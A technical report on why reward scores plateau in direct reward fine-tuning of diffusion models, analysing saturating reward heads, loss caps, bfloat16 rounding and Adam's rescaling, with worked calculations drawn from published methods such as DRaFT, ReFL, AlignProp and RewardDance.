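# Saturating reward scores and vanishing gradients in direct reward fine-tuning of diffusion models

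## How does a score train a diffusion model, and where can the gradient be lost?

Direct reward fine-tuning adjusts an image or video generator after its main training. A second neural network scores each generated picture for its beauty or its match with the text prompt, and the training software computes how to change each adjustable weight in the generator to raise that score. Several groups published versions of the method for text-to-image models in 2023. In some runs, the score rises while the pictures get worse or start to look alike, which researchers call reward hacking. In others, the score stops rising, or plateaus, and the curve alone does not show why. Small changes to the picture may no longer change the score, which leaves training no slope to follow, or something may have broken the connection between the score and the weights. A plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean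 that the scoring network has no easy loopholes.

### Sampling and scoring

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with an array of random numbers, x_T, and removing noise in steps. At each step, a neural network takes the current array xₜ and the text prompt c and estimates the noise in xₜ. The sampler uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner array, xₜ₋₁. After T steps, usually 40 or 50 in the experiments below, the sampler reaches x₀. In Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of this research, the arrays are compressed "latents", and a separate decoder turns x₀ into pixels. With the common DDIM sampler, only the starting noise is random, so the same x_T and prompt always give the same picture.

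The training software adds known amounts of noise to real images, and the network learns to estimate that noise. This training doesn't take into account whether people like the images the model produces. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that most users want something else, such as pictures that people find attractive, rather than a faithful copy of the training distribution.

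A reward model supplies the missing objective. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built one from 136,892 comparisons between pictures that shared a prompt. Their network f takes a prompt and a picture and returns one number, and its training minimises

−log σ(f(c, better picture) − f(c, worse picture)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters this loss. Adding a constant to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the number has no natural zero, and nothing in the formula gives it a ceiling. The logistic curve does flatten out at both ends, but here it belongs to the reward model's own training. Whoever fine-tunes a generator works with f itself, unless they add a squashing function of their own. (Other reward models end in different kinds of layer, and some of those do have ceilings.)

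The score only roughly predicts which images people prefer. On test pairs, ImageReward gave the higher score to the image people chose 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an image can score well and still look bad.

### Using the value of the score, or its slope

There are two main ways to train a generator on such a score. Black and colleagues took the one that reinforcement-learning researchers call policy-gradient training. Their algorithm, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a decision with a known probability, generates a batch of pictures, scores them, and makes the steps behind high-scoring pictures more probable. Its gradient is

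E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ],

with ∇ taken over the generator's weights. The reward r appears only as a number to multiply by. It can therefore come from any source at all, and one of the rewards that Black and colleagues used was the size of the picture as a JPEG file.

Direct reward fine-tuning requires a differentiable reward model. It computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, which gives a direction of improvement for every pixel, and backpropagates this gradient into the generator. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a survey, notes that policy-gradient methods don't use this gradient even when the reward model could provide it. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), direct fine-tuning maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient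 method. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), it took 48 minutes to reach a human-preference score that DDPO reached in about 23 hours on the same four GPUs.

Direct reward fine-tuning depends on the slope of the reward. A reward that equals 1 for every picture above some quality threshold and 0 for every picture below it has zero slope almost everywhere, so direct reward fine-tuning learns nothing from it. DDPO can still learn if the batch includes pictures on both sides of the threshold. If they all fall on one side, DDPO fails too, because a constant reward makes the expected gradient zero. In a similar case, Black and colleagues' original model never succeeded at drawing "a dolphin riding a bike", and they judged that this prompt would have been unlikely to improve if they had trained on it alone. Flow-GRPO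 and DanceGRPO, two newer policy-gradient methods, have the same weakness. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes them as DDPO's formulation with a group average as the baseline. They compare each reward with the mean of its group, so they learn nothing from a group of identical scores.

### One training step

The quantity to maximise is the average reward over prompts and starting noise:

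J(θ) = E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ],

where θ stands for the trainable weights and "sample" for the whole denoising run. In the set-up of Clark and colleagues, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise, and run 50 DDIM steps to get x₀.
2. Decode x₀ into a picture.
3. Pass the picture, and for most reward models the prompt too, through the reward model to get a score.
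4. Backpropagate: apply the chain rule from the score back through the reward model, the decoder and some or all of the sampling steps.
5. Update the weights with the AdamW optimiser, after clipping the gradient if its overall size exceeds a set limit.

Training changes only a small set of weights added to the generator. A layer that used to compute W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx, where W₀ stays frozen and the thin matrices A and B are the LoRA weights. One reason to train only these weights is to save memory, since backpropagation needs the intermediate results of all 50 steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the memory needed for the naive approach at about a terabyte on the GPU. LoRA weights halved it, and gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest, brought it down to 15 gigabytes.

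Optimisers usually minimise a loss, so training needs a function that turns the reward into one. Xu and colleagues call this function the reward-to-loss map and write it φ. Prabhudesai and colleagues negate the reward, as do Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) in *ImageReFL*. Xu and colleagues chose a ReLU, which is exactly flat on one side of its threshold, so it can shut off the gradient even when the reward model is working normally.

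The best-known versions of the method differ mainly in how far back the gradient goes:

- ReFL, from Xu and colleagues, stops sampling at a random late step, jumps from there to a predicted clean picture, scores the prediction, and sends the gradient through that single jump.
- DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, finishes the picture and sends the gradient back through every sampling step.
- DRaFT-K, from the same paper, finishes the picture and sends the gradient back through the last K steps only; K is the truncation depth.
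- AlignProp, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, also finishes the picture but draws K at random between 0 and 50.

All 50 sampling steps use the same LoRA weights, so even with a small K, an update computed from the last step also changes the earlier ones.

### The gradient as a product

Clark and colleagues at one point write the gradient as two factors, the slope of the reward with respect to the picture and the slope of the picture with respect to the weights. To find where a gradient can get lost it helps to split it further. The following expansion, made for this reference, is just the chain rule. Let s be the raw score inside the reward model before any squashing, h the function in the reward head that turns s into the reward r, I the decoded picture, and L = φ(r) the loss. For one picture,

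dL/dθ = φ′(r) · h′(s) · ∂s/∂I · ∂I/∂x₀ · Σₜ ( ∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ ),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to t = K, and ∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ counts only the direct use of the weights in that one step.

The slopes φ′(r) and h′(s) are single numbers. When the loss is simply the negative of an unsquashed score, they are −1 and 1, so they don't change the size of the gradient. If either slope is zero, the picture contributes nothing to the update, whatever the rest of the chain, though other pictures in the batch may still contribute. Saturation means that a large change in s hardly changes r or L, so the product of the two slopes is close to zero. A tiny but nonzero slope does not necessarily make the update tiny, because AdamW divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient size.

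The term ∂s/∂I is the reward model's sensitivity to each pixel, and all the information about direction comes from it. Its size is a poor guide to its usefulness. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator so that an image classifier would label its mice, dogs and bears as cats. The gradient was strong enough to train on, but the animals acquired cat-like textures while mostly keeping their own shapes, and no person would call them cats. The term can also change abruptly between near-identical pictures. In another experiment, the group tried to save computation by calculating the pixel gradient once and reusing it for several slightly re-noised copies of the same picture. Training became unstable and the model learned little. They thought this might be because the gradient differs from copy to copy.

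The next factor, ∂I/∂x₀, is the Jacobian of the decoder, which is the matrix of all the partial derivatives of the decoder's outputs with respect to its inputs. The gradient has to pass through the decoder even though the decoder stays frozen.

The gradient can shrink or grow sharply as it passes back through the sampling steps. The factor ∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁ is a product of t − 1 Jacobians, one for each step between xₜ₋₁ and the finished latent, so at t = 50 there are 49. As a toy calculation for this report, suppose every step multiplies the gradient by 0.8. The earliest step's contribution then shrinks to about 0.00002 of its original size, while a multiplier of 1.2 would make it grow about 7,600-fold. Real Jacobians stretch some directions and shrink others. Researchers expected both vanishing and exploding gradients, but Clark and colleagues measured growth.

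The final factor, ∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ, vanishes if the matrices B and A both start at zero, and training then never begins. Their product BA has to start at zero so that the generator begins unchanged, but setting one matrix to zero is enough for that, and this is standard practice.

Even if none of these factors removes the gradient, it may be too noisy to be of much use. In their smaller experiments, Clark and colleagues computed each update from four pictures. They built a variant, DRaFT-LV, that adds fresh noise to the finished picture, denoises it again and combines the resulting gradients. It learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-K with K = 1, which gives some idea of how much noise alone had slowed learning.

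### Four other readings of a plateau

The rest of the evidence has to test whether a score that stopped rising under optimisation shows that the reward model is hard to exploit.

Clark and colleagues treat reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in the reward, and efficient fine-tuning as a way to find them. When a run finds a loophole, anyone can inspect it. Finding none is weaker evidence in the reward model's favour, because that result also depends on how good the search was. The search here follows a gradient that is a long product of factors, and any one of them can spoil the search.

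The score may be flat around the images the model generates. Small changes to those images might still raise the raw score, but the reward head or the reward-to-loss map can remove the gradient the optimiser needs to find them. A head that squashes its output is flat at low scores as well as high ones, so training can stall in its first steps while every image still scores badly. A reward model in this state looks hard to exploit only because its gradients are useless, which is known as gradient masking.

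The score can also have a usable slope that the optimiser fails to follow, because the gradient explodes on the way back through the sampler, noise obscures it, or the learning rate is badly chosen. Clark and colleagues trained against the same reward model for the same number of steps and reached clearly different scores depending on the truncation depth K. If a lower score meant a more robust reward model, this one would be more robust at some values of K than at others, which makes no sense because the reward model doesn't change with K.

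The gradient may also be close to zero because the reward has reached its maximum. In one experiment, Prabhudesai and colleagues tried to remove books from pictures by setting the reward to 1 minus an object detector's confidence that books were present. A model can reach the maximum reward of 1 either by leaving the books out or by drawing books that the detector misses, so the reward can plateau there even if the model is only exploiting the detector. A near-zero gradient alone therefore doesn't show whether the reward has reached its maximum or is flat for some other reason.

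The last possibility is that the experimenters held the model back on purpose. Xu and colleagues multiplied their reward loss by 0.001 and also kept training on ordinary images, to avoid rapid overfitting. Clark and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls the LoRA weights towards zero and so pulls the generator towards its original state. They also tried early stopping, which ends the curve before it can flatten or collapse. A table of final scores would not show whether a run was stopped early or flattened on its own.

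A common way to restrain fine-tuning is to penalise the model for moving away from the original, and this makes it possible to calculate where the average score will level off. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the penalised goal as E[r(x)] − α · KL(q‖p). Here p is the distribution of pictures from the original model, q is the distribution from the fine-tuned one, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p. The best possible q is proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/α). For a calculation made for this report, suppose the original model's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Weighting that curve by exp(r/α) moves its mean to μ + σ²/α. With σ = 1 and α = 0.5, the average score rises by two standard deviations and stays there, even if the reward model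 has many loopholes at higher scores.

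## Which reward scores can go flat?

The slopes of the reward head, h′(s), and of the reward-to-loss map, φ′(r), have short formulas. Anyone who knows the last few operations of a reward model and its loss can therefore work out where these slopes vanish before training starts. These points differ greatly between models. A reward that is a probability goes flat at both ends of its range. HPSv2, a widely used preference score, could go flat in principle, but fine-tuning has not brought it near that point. A cap in the loss can flatten any score. The slopes and worked figures below are this report's own calculations, except where the text names a source.

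### The probability of "yes"

Some newer reward models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take in pictures and text and reply in text. The developer shows the VLM a generated picture, asks a yes-or-no question about it and uses the probability of "yes" as the reward. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained VLMs of 1 to 26 billion parameters to give this kind of reward, then used them to fine-tune two ByteDance generators, Seedream 3.0 for images and Seedance 1.0 for video. It fine-tuned the generators with ReFL, so the gradient had to pass through the probability of "yes".

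A VLM computes a raw number zⱼ, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The probability of "yes" is

p = exp(z_yes) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_yes) turns this into the logistic function:

p = σ(s), with s = z_yes − log Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum now leaves out "yes".

The number s is the raw score. It equals log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of "yes", and when "no" is the only serious rival it is close to z_yes − z_no. The slope of the head is

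dp/ds = p(1 − p),

which peaks at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero on both sides. A developer could also use log p as the reward, or s itself, and the slopes then look quite different:

| Probability p | Log-odds s | Slope of p | Slope of log p | Slope of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

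The slope of log p with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p. Taking the logarithm therefore removes the flatness for pictures that score badly, but for pictures that score well, log p is as flat as p. The log-odds are never flat, but they also have no ceiling, so training keeps raising a picture's score long after the answer "yes" is practically certain.

Flat ends also change how much each picture in a batch contributes to the update. Suppose nine pictures have p = 0.99, one has p = 0.5, and all ten raw scores are equally sensitive to the pixels. The picture at p = 0.5 supplies about 74% of the total slope when the reward is p, compared with 10% when the reward is the log-odds. An optimiser such as Adam can enlarge a small update, but it can't restore the balance between pictures, because it receives only their combined gradient.

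Any classifier or detector whose confidence comes from a logistic function has the same curve. If the detector in Prabhudesai and colleagues' book-removal experiment worked this way and was 99% sure that it saw a book, the slope would be 0.0099 in size, and the run would start in a flat region with nearly the worst possible reward. Scalar reward models can have the same problem. OpenDILab, an open-source project, documents one for images and video on its *reward model* page. The model passes its score through a sigmoid (another name for the logistic function) to keep it between 0 and 1. OpenDILab intends the model for policy-gradient training, which never uses the slope, but anyone who reused it for direct reward fine-tuning would have to deal with the flat ends of the curve.

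#### What sets the probability in RewardDance

In RewardDance, p depends on two pictures because the VLM judges whether the new picture is better than a reference picture for the same prompt. To get the references, Wu and colleagues sampled up to 16 candidates per prompt from the generator as it was before this training, had the reward model compare them in pairs, and kept the winners. As the generator improves, its pictures should beat these references more often, and p should drift towards 1.

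A harder reference would counteract that. Suppose the raw score is the new picture's lead in quality over the reference. A lead of 4 gives p = 0.982 and a slope of 0.018. Against a reference that is 3 units better, the lead is 1 and the slope is 0.197, about 11 times as large. Wu and colleagues ran a related comparison on Seedream. People judged how well the fine-tuned model's pictures matched their prompts, and the model scored 83.6 out of 100 with the two best of 16 candidates as references and 80.6 with the two worst. This fits the idea that hard references keep the head out of its flat region, but better references may also just make comparisons more informative. Wu and colleagues attributed the result to reference quality and did not test the slope separately.

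Saturation probably also depends on where the answer comes in the VLM's reply. Wu and colleagues trained their models on replies with written reasoning, some with the answer before the reasoning and some with it after. For fine-tuning, they used the version that answers first because it was more efficient. Answering last would probably have made saturation worse. Once a reply has given reasons why the new picture is better, "yes" is almost the only word that can follow, so p would be close to 1 whatever small changes the generator made.

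The flat ends can't have held these runs back throughout, because the 26-billion-parameter reward model raised Seedream's score from 74.1 to 84.8. Wu and colleagues also compared types of head at 8 billion parameters. Seedream reached 80.7 with a conventional head, which returns an unsquashed number for a single picture, and 81.0 with a head that returns a yes-probability for a single picture. On FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator, the scores were 70.8 and 71.6. The yes-probability head therefore did slightly better on both generators, even though only it can saturate. This evidence is indirect, since the two reward models also learned their scores differently, and a good final score doesn't rule out a flat stretch late in the run. The main text includes reward curves but no measurement of the gradient at the head.

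Before fine-tuning, the probabilities are probably moderate. The largest model matched the human choice on 78% of held-out pairs similar to those it was trained on. If its confidence matched its accuracy, its average probability for the picture it scores higher would be 0.78, where the slope is 0.17. But fine-tuning changes the pictures, and the model's confidence on the new ones can rise even if its accuracy doesn't.

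The loss that trains the reward model can also push p into the flat regions. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tried fine-tuning a VLM's yes-probability with the usual preference loss, putting probabilities where the scores would go:

−log σ(p(better picture) − p(worse picture)).

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the highest chance this formula can assign to people preferring the better picture is σ(1), or 73%. Where people agree more often than that, the loss is lowest with one picture at p = 1 and the other at p = 0, which is where the slope vanishes. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of loss for their single-picture version, plus a small term that rewards the correct yes-or-no label and so also pushes p toward 0 or 1.

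Su and colleagues found that the yes-probability predicted human preferences about 2 percentage points less accurately than a conventional head, but kept much more of the VLM's ability to check counts, positions and combinations of objects. They did not backpropagate it into a generator, but their result gives developers a reason to choose this head despite its flat ends. Developers who choose it can still train the generator on s instead of p.

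#### Rounding to exactly zero

The slope p(1 − p) never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but it can on a computer. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training large models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring values are 1/256 apart, so the largest value below 1 is 255/256, and any p above 511/512 (about 0.998) rounds to 1. If the software then computes the slope from the stored value, it gets 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. That picture then contributes nothing to the update, and the optimiser can't fix this by rescaling the gradient, because zero stays zero at any scale.

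In bfloat16, p rounds to 1 and the slope becomes exactly zero when the raw score s is above 6.24. In 32-bit, this happens only above about 17.3. Computing the head in 32 bits therefore removes the exact zeros between those two scores, but the slope at p = 0.999 is still only 0.001. Low probabilities don't have this rounding problem because floating-point values are closely spaced near zero, so a p of 0.001 keeps a slope of about 0.001 even in bfloat16.

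#### The logarithm of the probability

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a paper on video generators, describes a baseline called Vanilla-DRF that uses log p as its reward. A frozen, general-purpose VLM receives the generated video and the question "Does this video match the prompt?", and the gradient of the answer's log-probability backpropagates through the last K sampling steps. The paper calls this a "logit-level" reward, and one figure caption mentions a logit difference, but the equation uses the log-probability. At p = 0.99, a true logit difference between "yes" and "no" would have a slope of 1, while the log-probability has a slope of 0.01. Vanilla-DRF can start from a video that fails badly, but its reward still flattens as the video improves.

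The full method scores more than one word. It uses several questions about each video, covering its match with the prompt, its physics and its visual quality. Each question has an answer prepared in advance, made up of "yes" or "no" and an explanation that averages about 50 tokens. The loss is the average of −log p over all those tokens. Each token has its own slope of 1 − p, so less predictable words in the explanation can still carry a gradient when "yes" is already certain.

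Adding explanations raised the method's score on VBench-2.0, a benchmark for video generators, from 53.30 with yes-or-no answers alone to 55.38. The extra slope doesn't seem to be the reason, however. In a control run, the researchers kept the explanations the same length but shuffled them, so that each question came with text written for another. Mismatched text should be harder to predict, which makes 1 − p larger, yet this run scored only 52.47. The gain evidently depends on the information the explanations contain about the video.

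### Cosine scores

HPSv2 and PickScore, two popular models of human preference, are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network that turns a picture and a text each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Wu and colleagues list both as CLIP-based reward models and describe the reward in that family as the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The HPSv2 scoring script in the Pref-Restoration code base, *hpsv2_scorer.py*, fits this description. It loads the version 2.1 weights and returns the product of the image and text embeddings, with no sigmoid or scaling factor. That product is the cosine when both embeddings have length 1, as CLIP's do by the time it compares them.

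A cosine is at most 1, so it must flatten somewhere. Let e be the image embedding before the software scales it to length 1, t the text embedding with length 1, and φₑ the angle between them. Then

r = e·t / |e| = cos φₑ.

Differentiating with respect to e gives

∂r/∂e = (t − r·e/|e|) / |e|,

and the length of this vector is sin φₑ / |e|. The bracket is the part of t that lies at right angles to e. Only that part can turn the image embedding towards the text, and it shrinks to nothing when the two already point the same way, or exactly opposite ways.

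Real scores are far from either case. Clark and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose images averaged 0.2695 on HPSv2, and raised the average to 0.3536 with DRaFT-LV. Between those scores, the angle between the embeddings falls from about 74 degrees to 69, and its sine falls from 0.963 to 0.935. The cosine head therefore loses about 3% of its slope over the whole run, which is too little to explain why an HPSv2 run would stall at 0.35. The score would have to pass 0.995 for the sine to fall to 0.1.

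Two other things can make a cosine score look flat. The first is the division by |e|. If fine-tuning produced pictures whose unscaled embeddings were ten times as long, the gradient at the same angle would be a tenth as large. The second is rounding when the scores are logged. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bfloat16 values are about 0.002 apart, so a curve recorded in that format has only about 43 steps between Clark and colleagues' starting and final scores. Progress smaller than one step would appear as a flat line, but rounding the logged scores doesn't change the gradient.

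Later processing can also reintroduce a flat region. Multiplying a cosine by a constant makes it steeper without moving the points where its slope is zero, but converting two scores into a preference probability can flatten the reward. With a multiplier of 100, two pictures whose cosines differ by 0.05 are 5 apart in log-odds, which gives a probability of 0.993 and a slope of 0.0066 with respect to the log-odds. A developer who trains on that probability therefore gets a nearly flat reward, even though the same reward model's score is steep.

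### Linear heads

The LAION aesthetic predictor scores a picture's beauty without using the prompt. IQA-PyTorch, a library of image-quality measures, includes a version whose five final layers together amount to a single linear layer (*Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*). They take the 768 numbers of a CLIP image embedding to 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally 1. Networks like this normally have a non-linear function such as a ReLU between the layers, but every ReLU in this code is commented out, and the remaining dropout layers do nothing during scoring.

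Without non-linear functions in between, five linear layers collapse into one. The 927,969 adjustable numbers in the head do the work of 769, a single weight vector w and a constant b:

r = w·e/|e| + b.

NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.aesthetic*, the documentation for a data-filtering tool, also calls the predictor a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings.

The code scales the embedding e to length 1 before it reaches the head. The score therefore lies between b − |w| and b + |w|, and behaves like a cosine score with a fixed vector in place of the prompt. Its gradient with respect to e has length |w| sin ψ / |e|, where ψ is the angle between e and w. The gradient vanishes only when e points in the same direction as w or in the opposite direction. A developer could compute ψ from the public weights during a run, but no published run seems to report it. If the head had ReLUs, a picture that switched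 off all 16 units in the last hidden layer would receive no gradient, even if its score was mediocre.

ImageReward's head has the same shape. In *ImageReward.py*, Xu (2023) stacks the same five linear layers without activations, then subtracts 0.167 from the result and divides by 1.033. Because the layers are linear and the code doesn't scale the feature vector to length 1 first, the head itself doesn't limit how high the score can go, and its slope with respect to the features is the same for every picture.

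A gradient can also disappear for a reason unrelated to slope. The script has one function for training, which keeps the score connected to the pixels, and another for ordinary scoring, which returns a plain number without that connection. The HPSv2 script also switches gradients off. Copying either scoring function into a direct fine-tuning program would produce correct rewards but no gradient.

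A constant slope in the head doesn't guarantee a useful gradient at the pixels, because the large network in front of the head may respond weakly to small changes in some pictures. No short formula identifies those pictures, so finding them requires measuring ∂s/∂I on the pictures the generator produces. The same applies to the conventional heads on VLM-based reward models, which Wu and colleagues describe as turning the VLM's internal features into a single number.

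### Caps and targets in the loss

A steep reward can still give a flat loss. The ReLU that Xu and colleagues chose for ReFL would, taken literally, make the pictures worse. ReLU(r) is max(0, r), which grows with the reward, so minimising it would push every positive score down to zero and leave the negative ones alone. The working version must contain at least a change of sign, and perhaps an offset too, but the main text of the paper gives neither. The natural candidate is a hinge:

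φ(r) = max(0, m − r).

Its slope is −1 for every reward below m and exactly 0 above it.

The lower m is, the sooner the gradient disappears. According to the documentation Xu and colleagues published with their code, ImageReward scores are roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator they fine-tuned, average 0.13. If their scores also have a standard deviation of 1, a hinge at m = 0 would give zero gradient for about 55% of the pictures from the first step, compared with about 3% for a hinge at m = 2. With m = 2, that share would grow to 50% once training raised the average score to 2, and to 84% at an average of 3. Xu and colleagues computed each reward update from 64 pictures, so at an average of 3 only about ten of them would still contribute.

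Unlike a probability, a capped reward flattens all at once, with its full slope just below the cap m and none just above it. The average reward can still climb somewhat past m, because the same weights generate every picture and an update that improves the low-scoring ones may also raise the others. The average then levels off at a height the developer chose.

Clipping the reward at m gives the loss −min(r, m), which differs from the hinge loss only by the constant m, so both have the same gradient everywhere. Clipping from below as well makes the reward flat for the worst pictures, so the model might never start improving on a difficult prompt.

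A developer can also choose a target r* and penalise the distance from it. The squared distance, (r − r*)², has a slope of 2(r − r*), which shrinks gradually as the reward approaches the target. The slope of the absolute distance, |r − r*|, keeps a magnitude of 1 until the reward reaches the target and then changes sign, so training lowers the reward of pictures that overshoot. With either penalty, the reward should settle near r*, even if the reward model is steep on both sides of it.

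The table gathers these cases. Its last column concerns the head or the map only.

| Head or map | Bound | Where the slope vanishes | Do training runs get there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability p (RewardDance) | 0 to 1 | Near 0 and near 1; exactly zero above about 0.998 in bfloat16 | Plausible late in a run; Wu and colleagues give no head gradients in their main text |
| Log-probability log p (Vanilla-DRF) | At most 0 | Near p = 1 | Plausible for videos that already pass; the main text of *Diffusion-DRF* gives no measurement |
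| Log-odds s | None | Nowhere | No |
| Cosine (HPSv2, PickScore) | −1 to 1 | Where the image and text embeddings point the same way or opposite ways | Not for HPSv2 after DRaFT-LV, where the sine is still 0.935 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | b − \|w\| to b + \|w\| | Where the image embedding lies along w or opposite to it | Unknown; no published run seems to report the angle |
| ImageReward's linear head | None set by the head | Nowhere in the head | No |
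| Hinge, or reward clipped from above | Loss stops falling at r = m | Every reward above m | Yes, once pictures pass m; the main text of the ReFL paper does not give m |
| Squared distance to a target | Loss is lowest at r = r* | At r* | Yes, if the run reaches its target |

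## Does a small gradient stop training?

A small gradient does not usually stop training. Clark and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, which rescales each gradient by its recent size, so a gradient a thousand times smaller can still produce steps of the same size. A flat reward can still stall training if the gradient is exactly zero, if it shrinks faster than the rescaling can adjust, or if another part of the loss dominates it. Unless a source is named, the figures below are this report's own calculations from Adam's formulas.

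### How Adam rescales a gradient

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the update for a weight θ whose gradient at step t is gₜ:

mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₜ

vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The learning rate α sets the step size, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba recommended β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

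If a flat reward head makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller, Adam's average gradient m is also 1,000 times smaller. Its average squared gradient v is a million times smaller, so √v is 1,000 times smaller too. The ratio m/√v stays the same, and so does the step. Plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, would take steps 1,000 times smaller.

*Unit Scaling* (2023) states that the cancellation is exact only if ε is zero and the scaling factor is the same at every step. A run that begins in a flat region comes close to meeting both conditions. With Adam, the book detector would therefore not slow the first steps, even if it started out 99% sure. Adam would also have cancelled the factor of 0.001 that Xu and colleagues put on their reward loss, if that had been the only loss. The factor can restrain training only because a second loss, on ordinary images, trains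 the same weights.

The step does shrink when successive gradients disagree. Kingma and Ba call m/√v a signal-to-noise ratio. Its magnitude is close to 1 when the gradients keep pointing the same way and close to 0 when they cancel out.

There is also direct evidence that Adam copes with flat losses. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, studied losses such as x⁴/4, which are extremely flat near their minimum. Plain gradient descent slows down more and more as it approaches, while Adam shrinks the remaining distance by a constant factor at every step. For x⁴/4 the factor is the fourth root of β₂. With β₂ = 0.999 the distance halves about every 2,800 steps, so progress continues but the optimiser's memory sets the pace. (Their analysis assumes gradients without noise and ε = 0.)

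### A sudden drop

That memory is a problem when the gradient shrinks partway through a run. Suppose a weight has had gradients of typical size 1 for long enough that v has settled at 1, and the reward then saturates so that the gradients drop to 0.01. The average m adjusts within about 50 steps, but v still contains the old squared gradients, which fade by only 0.1% per step. After n steps,

v = 0.999ⁿ + 0.0001 · (1 − 0.999ⁿ),

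and the step, relative to its old size, is 0.01/√v.

| Steps after the drop | Step size, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | 12% |
| 9,200 | 71% |
| 11,400 | 95% |

Recovery takes this long because v averages squared gradients. When the gradient drops 100-fold, its square drops 10,000-fold, and the old gradients' contribution to v takes about 9,200 steps to shrink by that much.

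Clark and colleagues used β₂ = 0.999, and their smaller experiments lasted 2,000 steps. In 2,000 steps after the drop, a weight would move about as far as it did in 43 steps before it. Leftover momentum would account for nine of those 43 steps' worth of movement, all within the first few dozen steps after the drop. If the drop came at step 500 of a 2,000-step run, the final steps would be about 3% of their earlier size. The reward curve would look flat, as if training had converged, but the optimiser would hardly have searched beyond the point where the slope fell. The flat curve would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the reward model has loopholes beyond that point.

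Their longer runs lasted 10,000 steps, which gives v more time to adjust, but a schedule also reduced the learning rate in proportion to 1/√t after the first 100 steps. If the same drop came at step 2,000, Adam's ratio would recover to about half its earlier value by the end of the run, but the schedule would leave the actual step at less than a quarter of its size before the drop. The schedule alone makes the last steps a tenth the size of the first ones, so even a healthy run should flatten somewhat.

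A gradual drop in the gradient can also shrink Adam's steps. The square root of v takes at least about 1,400 steps to halve, so the steps get smaller when the gradient falls faster than that. If the gradient falls 100-fold at a steady rate over 2,000 steps, the final step is again about 2.5% of its original size. In a run this short, nearly any severe saturation is fast enough to have this effect. Adam adjusts faster with a smaller β₂. With β₂ = 0.99, the step recovers to 71% of its original size about 920 steps after a sudden 100-fold drop.

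Even when Adam restores the speed at which the weights move, the reward curve may not show it, because each update now raises the reward very little. With a yes-probability head, raising the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9 is a large change in the raw score, but it lifts the reward only from 0.99 to 0.999. On a plot from 0 to 1 this looks like a plateau, though the generator may still be changing, and possibly getting worse.

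### Gradients that are zero or nearly zero

Rescaling doesn't help when the gradient is exactly zero, which happens above a cap in the loss or when a probability rounds to 1. If the gradient is zero for every image in every batch, m shrinks by 10% per step, the weights move by the equivalent of about nine more steps, and the reward has no further influence.

AdamW then starts to undo the training, because its weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction per step regardless of the gradient. The small experiments of Clark and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0004, so each step removes 0.004% of each LoRA weight. Over 2,000 steps, the matrices A and B each lose about 8%, and their product, which changes the generator, loses about 15%. The score would probably fall slowly instead of staying level.

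A nonzero gradient smaller than ε has nearly the same effect as a zero gradient. If a weight's gradient stays at ε, its step is half the normal size. At a tenth of ε, the step is 9% of normal, and below that it shrinks in proportion to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) calls this "epsilon underflow".

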